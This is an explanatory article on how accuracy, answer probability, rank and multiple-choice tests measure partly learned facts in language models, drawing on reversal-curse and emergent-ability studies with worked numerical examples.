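# Accuracy, likelihood, rank and multiple choice as tests of partly learned facts in language models

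## What it means for a model to know a trained fact partly

A large language model can know a fact from its training text only partly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about the band, but fail to name the band when asked about the club. It may still give "Oasis" a higher probability than most other bands. Whether it knows the fact then depends on whether the tester looks at the text it generates, the probability of the right answer, the rank of that answer among its rivals, or the model's choice from a list of options.

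*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) notes that the literature has no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions from philosophy, which differ over such things as whether a true belief also needs a justification. The usual practical test is much cruder and checks only whether the model correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro and colleagues object that a model may answer Berlin to that wording and Hamburg to another. They also warn that the probability of a statement, taken alone, is weak evidence of belief, since a model gives fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. They instead treat belief as confidence in one value relative to the other values that could replace it.

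### Next-token probabilities and the probability of an answer

Given a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The network outputs only this list, so producing text requires a separate rule for choosing one token from it. The chosen token is added to the input, and the model computes a new list for the next position.

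Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so in the toy example it would pick "that" about 8% of the time.

Question answering works the same way. Jurafsky and Martin's prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". The model should then make "Charles" a very likely next token, and, once "Charles" is in place, "Darwin" the likeliest after it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the question and the earlier answer tokens already in view:

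P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.6 and "Darwin" a probability of 0.9 after "Charles". The answer "Charles Darwin" then has probability 0.54. If "Robert" has probability 0.05 after "Charles", and "Darwin" has probability 0.99 after "Charles Robert", then "Charles Robert Darwin", which is also correct, has a probability of only about 0.03. Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one, so longer answers tend to score lower. When a fact has several correct wordings, its probability is also split among them.

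Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of "Charles Darwin" is ln 0.6 + ln 0.9, or about −0.62. The difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, so a gap of 0.69 means that one answer is about twice as probable as the other, whether their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25 or 0.002 and 0.001.

### Fine-tuning and invented facts

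Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers inside it, to give more probability to the token that came next in the training text. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning continues on a smaller set of new text. A trained fact is one that appeared in either. Putting a fact in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so a tester who wants to measure what the model learned in training leaves the fact itself out of the question.

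Much of this research uses invented facts. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) point out in *FictionalQA* that it is very hard to establish how often a real fact appeared in the training text, and its wording and order are also hard to trace. They had a language model write news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about events that never happened, so the facts in them are unlikely to interact with anything from pretraining. They also put each question to a strong model that had not seen the documents, and their multiple-choice tests use only the questions it could not answer.

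Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, use invented biographies, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, company and location. None of these attributes follows from the others, so a model cannot use reasoning to work out one it has not learned. They distinguish memorisation, which lets a model repeat the sentence it saw, from knowledge, which lets it use the information in another form. To test for knowledge, they evaluate the model on sentence patterns it never saw for that person.

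Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) warn in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that using invented facts can make a model look less capable than it is, because the set-up is artificial and far from the way developers train leading models. They also warn that real facts can make a model look more capable than it is.

### Forward, reversed and composed questions

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on short sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A forward question gives the part of the fact that came first in the training sentence and asks for the second, as in "Who is Daphne Barrington?" A reversed question gives the second part and asks for the first, as in "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?"

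Whether a question is forward or reversed depends only on the order of the training text. Another of their training sentences is "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", so "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" is the forward question for that fact, even though it asks for a name, as the reversed question about Barrington does. Calderon and colleagues make the same distinction for facts in Wikipedia articles, calling the questions direct and reverse.

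The two directions are logically equivalent, but they differ in the training loss. Training on the Barrington sentence rewards a model for predicting the film from the name, but not the name from the film, because the name comes first in the sentence. It is therefore unsurprising that Berglund and colleagues found that models trained in one order almost never produce the answer in the other. This doesn't settle whether the right name has become any more likely than a wrong one.

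To answer a composed question, a model needs two facts that it learned separately. In the data of Balesni and colleagues, one fact is that Russ is married to Hay and another is that Hay was born in Showing. The composed question is in which city Russ's spouse was born. Hay is the bridge entity, which is needed for the answer but does not appear in the question.

With a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so "Hay" appears before "Showing". Without one, it must give the city immediately, and any joining of the two facts must happen inside the network. Invented facts are especially important here because a web page might directly answer a question about real ones, such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was, and the model could answer correctly by recalling that page.

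Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one setting that resembles the original text, for instance when the prompt is the source passage up to the missing word. They count it as known only if the model passes all four of their questions, two direct and two reverse, by getting more than half of its gradable answers right on each. In their title, "empty shelves" are facts that a model has not encoded, and "lost keys" are facts that it has encoded but cannot recall. By these definitions, a model that can complete the Barrington sentence but cannot name the film's director has encoded the fact but does not know it.

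Gekhman and colleagues prefer to treat knowledge of a fact as a matter of degree. They pair each correct answer with each plausible incorrect one and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score may come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal states, so a model can know the same fact to different degrees depending on which is used.

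### Recall, recognition and chance

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, distinguish recall, the active retrieval of information in response to a cue, from recognition, identifying something as familiar when it is presented. They take these terms from research on human memory and note that they describe what a task demands and need not stand for separate processes. Asking a language model "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" without listing options tests recall, while asking it to pick the director from four names tests recognition.

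Psychologists disagree about how deeply recall and recognition differ. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, a paper on knowledge tests for people, describes the "discontinuity hypothesis", which holds that they are fundamentally different memory processes. On this view, recall needs a search followed by a decision, while recognition may need only one of these phases. According to the paper's subtitle, however, fact knowledge does not change with response format.

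Multiple-choice testing is more complicated with language models, because a tester doesn't have to show the model the options. Options printed in the prompt become part of the input and may change every probability that follows. The tester can instead give only the question, measure the probability of each option as a free answer, and count the most likely one as the model's choice.

Both methods need a zero point, or chance level. This is the score expected from a model that knows what kind of answer fits a question but not which answer is right. With four equally plausible options, it is 25%. For probabilities, Zucchet and colleagues imagine a model that has learned how common each birthplace is in the biographies but not who was born where. The lowest average loss it can reach is the entropy of the birthplaces, a measure of how evenly they are spread; for 30 equally common answers, that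 is ln 30, or about 3.40. A model with a lower average loss must have learned something about particular people. Balesni and colleagues use a more direct method, a random-answer baseline. They compare the loss on the right answers with the loss on answers taken from other questions in the test.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on 30 invented facts of the form "name is description", as in the design of Berglund and colleagues. A tester asks the reversed question about the film, to which the right answer is Daphne Barrington, and records the probability the model gives to each name as a reply. For simplicity, each name is a single token. The probabilities that follow are also invented.

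| Group of names | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| The right name | 1 | 0.004 |
| Other trained names, likelier than the right one | 3 | above 0.004 |
| Other trained names, less likely than the right one | 26 | below 0.004 |
| Real-world names, likelier than the right one | 12 | above 0.004, the highest 0.12 |
| All remaining names | thousands | below 0.004 |

The 29 wrong trained names have an average probability of 0.001. All the test results below come from this one distribution, so they differ only because the tests measure different things.

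Greedy decoding returns the real-world name, which has a probability of 0.12 and is wrong, so the model scores zero on this question. Sampling would hardly help, since the right name would come up about four times in a thousand tries.

The model favours the right name over the average of the other names it learned alongside it. The right name's log-probability is ln 0.004, or about −5.52, and the log of the other names' average probability, 0.001, is about −6.91. The advantage is ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that had learned nothing about which trained name belongs to the film would on average show no advantage. The size of the advantage depends a little on how the tester averages. The three strong rivals take more than 0.012 of the 0.029 that the wrong trained names share, which leaves the other 26 with less than 0.00066 each on average. Averaging the log-probabilities instead gives these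 low values more weight, so the advantage comes out larger than 1.39.

Fifteen names rank above the right one, 12 from the real world and three from the training set, so its overall rank is 16. Among the 30 trained names alone its rank is 4, compared with an average of 15.5 for a random ordering. By Gekhman and colleagues' measure, with the trained names as the plausible answers, the right name ranks above the wrong one in 26 of 29 pairings, or about 90%. A single question is weak evidence, though, because a random ordering would put the right name fourth or better in 4 cases out of 30, about 13%.

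The choice of candidates matters just as much for the loss. The model's loss on this question is 5.52, compared with 3.40 for guessing uniformly among the 30 trained names, because most of its probability goes to names outside the training set. If the probabilities are rescaled so that the 30 trained names share all of the probability, the right name gets 0.004 out of 0.033, about 12%, and the loss falls to 2.11. Whether the same output beats chance therefore depends on whether the model must work out for itself that the answer is a trained name.

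Suppose a multiple-choice test offers the right name and three wrong ones drawn at random from the 29 other trained names, and counts the name the model gives the highest probability as its choice. The model chooses correctly whenever the options include none of the three trained names it considers more likely than the right one. The probability of that is (26/29) × (25/28) × (24/27), or about 71%, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the three wrong options came instead from the 12 real-world names the model considers more likely than the right one, its success rate would be zero.

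## Exact-match accuracy of the greedy answer

Exact-match accuracy is the simplest test of whether a model can state a fact. The tester writes a question followed by a cue such as "A:", and the model replies by greedy decoding, choosing the most likely token at each step until it produces a line break or a marker that ends the answer. A program then scores the reply 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average score over all the questions. Some testers first convert both strings to lowercase and remove punctuation, so that "daphne barrington." matches "Daphne Barrington".

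### A threshold at every token

Greedy decoding produces the right answer only if each of its tokens is the likeliest one at its position. This condition must hold at every position i:

P(right token i | question, right tokens before i) > P(any other token | question, right tokens before i)

The score depends only on whether the correct token is more probable than every other token at each position. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of "Daphne" as the first token of the answer from 0.0001 to 0.30, while "Steven" stays at 0.31. The correct token is now 3,000 times as likely, but the score is still zero. If "Daphne" gains another 0.02, the score becomes one, provided that "Barrington" is then the most probable next token. A token with a probability above 0.5 is always chosen, but one at 0.05 can also be chosen if the rest of the probability is spread thinly over thousands of other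 tokens.

Greedy decoding can miss the answer that is most probable as a whole. Suppose the correct name is "Daphne Barrington", and the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "Mary" as the first token and 0.35 to "Daphne". After "Mary", the most likely surname has a probability of 0.2, so the best full name beginning with "Mary" has a probability of 0.08. After "Daphne", "Barrington" has a probability of 0.95, so the correct name has a probability of about 0.33. Greedy decoding returns the name beginning with "Mary", and the model scores zero, although the correct name is about four times as probable.

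Sampling has no such threshold. The chance that a sampled reply is right is the product of the token probabilities, so it rises with every gain in them, but it starts very low. If an answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, a sampled reply is right once in 10,000 tries. At 0.6 per token the chance is about 0.13. In 100 samples, a tester will almost certainly see no correct replies at 0.1 and about 13 at 0.6. Greedy decoding is always right at 0.6, while at 0.1 the result depends on whether another token is more probable. Early progress is therefore hard to see with either method, because a rival token is still ahead under greedy decoding and the product is still tiny under sampling.

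### The experiments of Berglund and colleagues

The best-known failures on reversed questions come from exact-match tests. Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions, and divided them at random into three groups of 30 facts. In one group the training sentences gave the name first, and in another they gave the description first. The third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, in the hope that the model would learn from it that such facts can be turned round. With 30 wordings of each fact in each order, the training set came to 3,600 short documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on it, then tested the facts from the two one-way groups with ten new prompts each, at temperature zero, a setting that amounts to greedy decoding. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

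| Order in training | Forward question | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% (answer is a description) | 0.0% (answer is a name) |
| Description, then name | 96.7% (answer is a name) | 0.1% (answer is a description) |

The 50.0% partly reflects the scoring, since a name is easier to match exactly than a description. A model that gets each token right 96.6% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a four-token name correctly about 87% of the time but a 20-token description only about half the time. A description can also be worded in more ways. Berglund and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-3 model on a larger set, with 100 facts per group and 100 wordings of each. In a single run, it scored 99.9% on forward questions that asked for names and 9.8% on those that asked for descriptions. They suggest that the greater variety of wordings may have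 lowered the score on descriptions.

Answer length doesn't explain the reversed results, because the 96.7% and 0.0% scores both come from questions whose answer is a name, which makes them the fairest pair to compare. String comparison can also mark a reversed answer correct. When Berglund and colleagues put the fact itself in the prompt, with three worked examples, and asked for it in the other order, GPT-3 models of every size scored between 96.67% and 100%.

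Guessing a random name from the right group of 30 would also have beaten the reversed scores. It would be correct about 3.3% of the time, so the model was apparently not choosing among those names at all. Scores stayed near zero when Berglund and colleagues tried other training settings on the smallest GPT-3 model and on Meta's Llama-7b. They also found no detectable difference between the probability of the right name and that of a random name.

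In their second fine-tuning experiment, they trained some models on instructions of the form "Answer this question with that answer" and others on "Answer with that answer when you see this question". One of the 1,100 question-answer pairs was "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". Training also included worked examples for 1,000 of the pairs, and the test used the other 100. Llama-1 models scored above 80% when the instruction gave the question first and below 7% when it gave the answer first.

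The 7% is higher than a model would score by giving random answers from its training set. Berglund and colleagues still attribute it to chance, because the answers are related in meaning to the questions. A model that has learned none of the pairings can guess that a question about a book calls for a book title, and so score slightly above zero. In one training run they plotted, accuracy fluctuated between 0% and 7% without settling.

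In their third experiment, Berglund and colleagues used real people and no fine-tuning. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of celebrity and parent. They then asked it to name a child of each parent, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the mother of Tom Cruise. Because a correct reply might name a sibling instead of the celebrity, they drew ten replies to each question and counted a success if at least one named the celebrity. GPT-4 succeeded 33% of the time.

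The two percentages have different denominators. The reversed questions cover only the parents GPT-4 had already named, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction, and comparing the two percentages understates the gap. In a chart in the same paper, GPT-4 scores 28% on the reversed questions, which seems to be the average over single replies. If so, counting a question as correct when at least one of ten replies was right added only five points to reach 33%.

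Other features of the test could have lowered the reversed score. The prompt allowed the reply "I don't know", which counts as a failure whatever the model's probabilities were. Berglund and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, so they repeated the test on Llama-1 models without such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. In a post introducing the paper, Berglund, Tong and colleagues add that GPT-4 can sometimes name Cruise as Pfeiffer's son under a different prompt. They expected GPT-4 to fail more reliably on less famous celebrities whose surname differs from the parent's. They call their conclusions from this test tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

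All of these experiments date from 2023. GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama-1 are now several generations old, so the percentages don't indicate how often a current model would name the right celebrity.

### Looser ways of scoring a reply

Exact match penalises harmless differences in wording. One of several ways to relax it is to count shared words. A common version, F1, is twice the number of words that the reply and the reference share, divided by their combined length. For example, if the reference is "the director of A Journey Through Time" (seven words), the reply "the acclaimed director of the virtual reality masterpiece A Journey Through Time" (12 words) shares all seven and scores 14/19, or 0.74, where exact match would give zero.

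Word overlap also gives credit to wrong answers. "The composer of Abyssal Melodies" shares only "the" and "of" with the reference but scores 4/12, or 0.33. The problem is worse for names, because "Daphne Smith" would score 0.5 against "Daphne Barrington" while naming a different person. A tester therefore needs to know what wrong answers typically score before treating a low average as evidence of partial knowledge.

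A tester can instead give the question, the reference answer and the reply to a second language model and ask whether the reply is correct. This grader can accept a paraphrase, a nickname or a full sentence containing the right name, but it can also wrongly accept a plausible near miss. More importantly for reversed questions, neither a grader nor word overlap removes the threshold, since greedy decoding must still produce the right answer for the model to get credit. If the right answer is "Daphne" but it ranks just behind "Steven", greedy decoding returns "Steven", which is wrong under any sensible scoring.

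The tester can also ask for only part of the answer, such as the last name. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that this can overturn the result. They added a reversed copy of each training text so that the model would also see each fact in the other order. One version reversed the text word by word, so "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" became "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Another kept names in their normal order and reversed everything around them. A third cut the text into random segments and reversed the order of the segments.

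The tests of these methods used biographies of 100,000 invented people, and each biography began with the person's name. The reversed question gave all six of a person's details and asked for the name. Training included such questions about half of the people, and the test covered the other half.

| Training text | Full name correct | Last name correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 0.2% |
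| With word-by-word reversal | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| With reversal that keeps names in order | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| With reversal of random segments | 99.8% | 1.1% |

If only full names were tested, word-by-word reversal would seem to have achieved nothing, although the model could supply almost every surname. In the word-by-word text, the surname comes directly after the biographical details, so the model learns to predict it from them but gets no practice at predicting the first name from them. When the names stay in order, the model learns to go from the details to the first name and then to the surname, and it fails if it has to skip the first name. Golovneva and colleagues compare the earlier part of the name to a chain of thought that the model needs to reach the later part.

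Asking for a last name is a separate test from asking for a full name, and a model may fail the first while passing the second. Changing the amount of information in the prompt also changes the test. When Golovneva and colleagues gave only the birth date instead of all six details, accuracy stayed at or below 0.2% under every method, even though two of the methods had reached 99% or more with all six. They explain that the model ties the name to all the details jointly. The row for ordinary training stands out because asking for only the last name hardly helps there, and the model gives neither the full name nor the last name.

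Another of their experiments shows that accuracy can fall on longer answers for different reasons. They paired invented names made of code words, such as "a12 a64", and trained models on all the pairs in one direction and half of them in the other. On the remaining half, models trained with word-by-word reversal gave the correct name 95.8% of the time when names had two words, 16.9% with three words and 2.0% with five. If errors accumulated at a constant rate per word, 95.8% on two words would mean about 94% on three and 90% on five. The steeper fall suggests that the models had trouble putting a longer name back into its normal order. Models given ordinary training scored 0.0% at every length.

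### Apparent jumps in ability

How much a strict metric hides is also a question in a wider dispute about large models. Researchers call an ability emergent when small models perform no better than random and models beyond a certain size perform far better, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the metric. They begin with the assumption that the probability of getting a single token right improves smoothly as models grow. If an answer has L tokens, each is right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, then:

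accuracy ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, equal steps in p produce very different curves:

| Chance that one token is right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 |

Accuracy looks flat and then rises sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls by one at every step. The formula treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation.

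"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in accuracy come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. Scoring the same replies by token edit distance made the improvement look gradual. This metric counts how many tokens must change to make the reply correct. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. A test of 100 questions cannot measure an accuracy of 0.1%, so part of the apparent jump came from tests that were too short. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under exact match or an all-or-nothing multiple-choice score.

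Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think their explanation fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right sum is 9724 and a model replies 2724, only one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. They add that the smooth accuracy curves in the longer test are plotted on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. The objection to edit distance is at least as strong for trained facts, since one wrong token in a name usually gives a different person's name.

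In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in performance using metrics that have no threshold. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tracked their performance on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Accuracy stayed at chance until the average loss on the training text fell to about 2.2, then rose. The probability of the correct option followed the same pattern.

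Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. This score improved before the turning point, but they argue that the improvement did not reflect knowledge of the answers. On four-option questions, a model that always chooses option A with full confidence gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither model knows which answer goes with which question, so only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge. They suspect that a similar effect explains the smooth Brier curves of Schaeffer and colleagues, and estimate that only the largest model in those curves beat random guessing.

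Their results on plain factual questions are more relevant to trained facts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions which they scored by exact match, accuracy rose smoothly from the start as the training loss fell. Average accuracy can rise smoothly even if each question has a threshold, because different facts cross it at different times. The average stays at zero only when a wrong answer ranks above the right one on practically every question, as happened with the reversed questions of Berglund and colleagues.

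Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. In one task the models trained on additions of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

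To check whether exact match had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the largest loss on any single token of the answer. This is a natural continuous counterpart because one wrong token spoils an exact match. If the largest loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every correct token has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding must produce the answer. The two clusters remained under this measure. The evidence comes from small models, and from larger ones in which the researchers reset the last layers and resumed training, because training a leading model hundreds of times would cost too much.

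Berti and colleagues describe an experiment closer to trained facts, in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. They found sharp transitions in how well models learned the biographies, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies in the mixture changed. The transitions also appeared in the loss on held-out text, which has no threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore holds for some jumps and fails for others, so a tester has to check each case with a continuous metric.

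### Reading a score of zero

A model can score zero whether the right name is a close second on every question or no more likely than a stranger's name. The debate over jumps gives reason to look for progress below the threshold, but a rise in the probability of the right answer is not enough to show it. Du and colleagues point out that the probability of the wrong options can rise during training along with that of the right one. For example, a model that learns to reply with a person's name will make every name more likely, including the right one, without learning who directed the film.

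A model can also score zero because of the form of its reply. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 80 versions of a small model resumed training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of models scored 25% or more and the other stayed near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four letters. Zhao and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to a failure to reply in the multiple-choice format. Among the weakest models, the continuous loss also separated groups that had similar accuracies.

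A test of only 30 facts cannot rule out a small success rate. But in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, other evidence supports reading the zero accuracy on reversed facts as a failure to learn them in that direction. The models replied with names, could reverse a fact given in the prompt, and gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

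## Comparing the probability of right and wrong answers

A model that gets no answers right may still have partly learned the facts, and a tester can look for signs of this by measuring the probability it gives the right answers. That probability means little alone, because it depends on the model, the prompt and the answer's length as well as on the fact. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OLMo 2, a model family whose training text is public. On questions about academic facts from that text, the 13-billion-parameter version answered correctly more often than the 7-billion-parameter version (79.8% against 75.5%), but its normalised-probability score was less than half as high (29.7 against 63.2).

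The usual measurement is therefore a difference between two answers to the same question, averaged over the facts:

advantage = average over facts of [log P(right answer | question) − log P(wrong answer | question)]

The advantage equals the loss on the wrong answers minus the loss on the right ones. An advantage of zero means that the model does not favour the right answers over the wrong ones.

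The advantage depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it shows progress long before greedy decoding returns the right answer. The average can still mislead, however. If one fact out of 30 becomes a thousand times more probable and the rest don't change, the average advantage is 6.9/30, or 0.23, the same as if every fact had become 26% more probable. A tester therefore needs to look at the separate facts too.

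### Choosing the wrong answer

Fine-tuning makes every invented name more likely. If a tester compares "Daphne Barrington" with real names picked at random, the right name could therefore get a higher probability even if the model had not connected any name to a description.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) uses the fictitious celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, with 120 training examples that ask for a random name from the dataset and give no description. A model that learned only from these examples would give each of the 120 names a probability of about 1/120, or a log-probability of −4.8. In the original experiments, the names had log-probabilities of around −10.5. If the wrong answers were real-world names, a rise from −10.5 to −4.8 would look like knowledge of the facts.

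Taking the wrong answer from the same training set controls for familiarity, since fine-tuning has made both answers more familiar. Berglund and colleagues cite evidence that familiarity also matters in ordinary pretraining. Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's output. Examples that gave the two parts of a fact in the opposite order from the prompt had far less influence, and seemed to help only by making the answer's words more likely in general.

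Comparing a model with itself before training does not remove this effect. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes the untrained base model as a reference when it measures how much of an earlier round of fine-tuning survives a later one. That suits its purpose, but for trained facts, a before-and-after comparison would count learning the names as well as learning the pairings.

Names from the same training set can also differ in how much the model has been trained to produce them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes a test that compares the right celebrity's name with three randomly selected incorrect ones. In the training data, one set of celebrities always has the name before the description, while another set appears in both orders. The test covers the first set. A wrong name from the second set has an unfair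 advantage because the model has already been trained to produce it after a description, so the fairest wrong answers are other names from the first set.

A tester may also deliberately choose a wrong answer that is a strong rival to the right one. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tells the model that the son of Michael is John, then asks for the father of John. The wrong answer is "John", the only other name in the prompt, so a negative difference means the model has reversed the relation. Because the fact is in the prompt, this test measures how well the model reads the prompt, not what it learned in training.

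### Scoring every question against every answer

A single wrong answer per question leaves much to luck, since some names are far more common than others. The tester can instead score every question with every answer in the set. With 30 facts, this gives 30 matched pairs and 870 mismatched ones. Here is a smaller case with invented log-probabilities:

| Question | Daphne | Uriah | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
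| Who directed the film? | −8 (right) | −8 | −5 |
| Who composed the song? | −9 | −7 (right) | −5 |
| Who wrote the novel? | −9 | −8 | −4 (right) |

"Mary" scores highest on every question because it is a common name. Taking the most probable name as the model's choice would therefore give one right answer in three, which is chance level. If each right answer were compared with one randomly chosen wrong answer, the difference for a single fact could be anything from −3, when "Daphne" is right and "Mary" is wrong, to +5, when "Mary" is right and "Daphne" is wrong.

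The matched pairs average −6.33 and the mismatched pairs −7.33, so the advantage is 1. Each name appears once among the matched pairs and twice among the mismatched ones, so its general popularity cancels out of the difference.

To remove the effect of a name's popularity, the tester subtracts its average score over the three questions: −8.67 for Daphne, −7.67 for Uriah and −4.67 for Mary. Every matched pair then scores 0.67 and every mismatched pair −0.33. The right name now scores highest on all three questions, which shows a small but consistent link between each question and its answer that the apparent preference for "Mary" had hidden.

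The subtraction does not correct for a model knowing what kind of answer a question needs. If the set mixed directors with book titles, a model could score well by favoring names for "who" questions and titles for questions about books. Wrong answers should therefore be of the same kind as the right one.

### Length and competing wordings

To offset the penalty on longer answers, researchers often divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, L:

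average log-probability = (1/L) × [log P(token 1 | question) + … + log P(token L | question, earlier tokens)]

Length normalisation, which compares answers by their average log-probability per token, can overcorrect for names, because the later parts of a name are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. For example, a one-token name might have a probability of 0.1, while a three-token name has a first token with a probability of 0.01 and two more that are certain. The short name is ten times as probable, but its average is −2.3 and the long name's is −1.5, so the long name scores higher. Choosing names with equal numbers of tokens avoids the problem.

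Comparing probabilities can also mislead when the right answer can be worded in several ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model assigns much of its probability to "bathtub", which is also right but is not an option. "Whirlpool bath" can therefore get a lower probability than a wrong option with a more common wording.

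They correct for this by dividing the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a short, neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". In logarithms this is a subtraction:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral phrase)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" always receives 2% of the probability the model gives to baths in general. If baths have a probability of 0.5 after the question and 0.001 after the neutral phrase, "whirlpool bath" has 0.01 and 0.00002. The ratio of its two probabilities is 500, the same as for baths in general, because the 2% cancels. "Puddle", with 0.02 after the question and 0.001 after the neutral phrase, has a higher probability after the question than "whirlpool bath" but a ratio of only 20. The correction works as long as each wording's share stays about the same across prompts. Subtracting an answer's average over other questions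 has the same effect, with those questions in place of the neutral phrase.

The scoring rule can change a model's result by 20 points or more. Holtzman and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 model several multiple-choice tests without training it further:

| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Corrected for neutral phrase | Neutral phrase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% | 10.6% |
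| HellaSwag (endings for a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% | 43.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% | 36.2% |

The corrected score came first on most of their tests, but each rule scored highest on one of the three shown here. The last column gives the model's accuracy when it chose an ending without seeing the question. It still reached 43.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing among four endings gives 25%. A model can therefore beat chance because the right answers are more natural text than the wrong ones. Tests of trained facts don't have this weakness if they reuse each right answer as a wrong answer to other questions.

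Listing the options in the prompt also reduces the probability that the model gives to other wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) found that the options then received nearly all of the model's probability, but accuracy did not always improve.

All of these calculations require the probability of an answer that the tester supplies, and some closed models do not return it. If an interface returns only generated text, or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, the tester cannot detect a right answer with a probability of 0.00003 and has to use accuracy instead.

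### The likelihood test on reversed facts

Berglund and colleagues measured these probabilities in GPT-3. They took the 30 facts that had appeared in training with the name first, and prompted the model with each description in ten new sentences. For each fact, they averaged the log-probability of the right name over the ten prompts, and did the same for a random wrong name from the fine-tuning set. They did this for four model sizes, with three fine-tuning runs per size, each using a different random seed.

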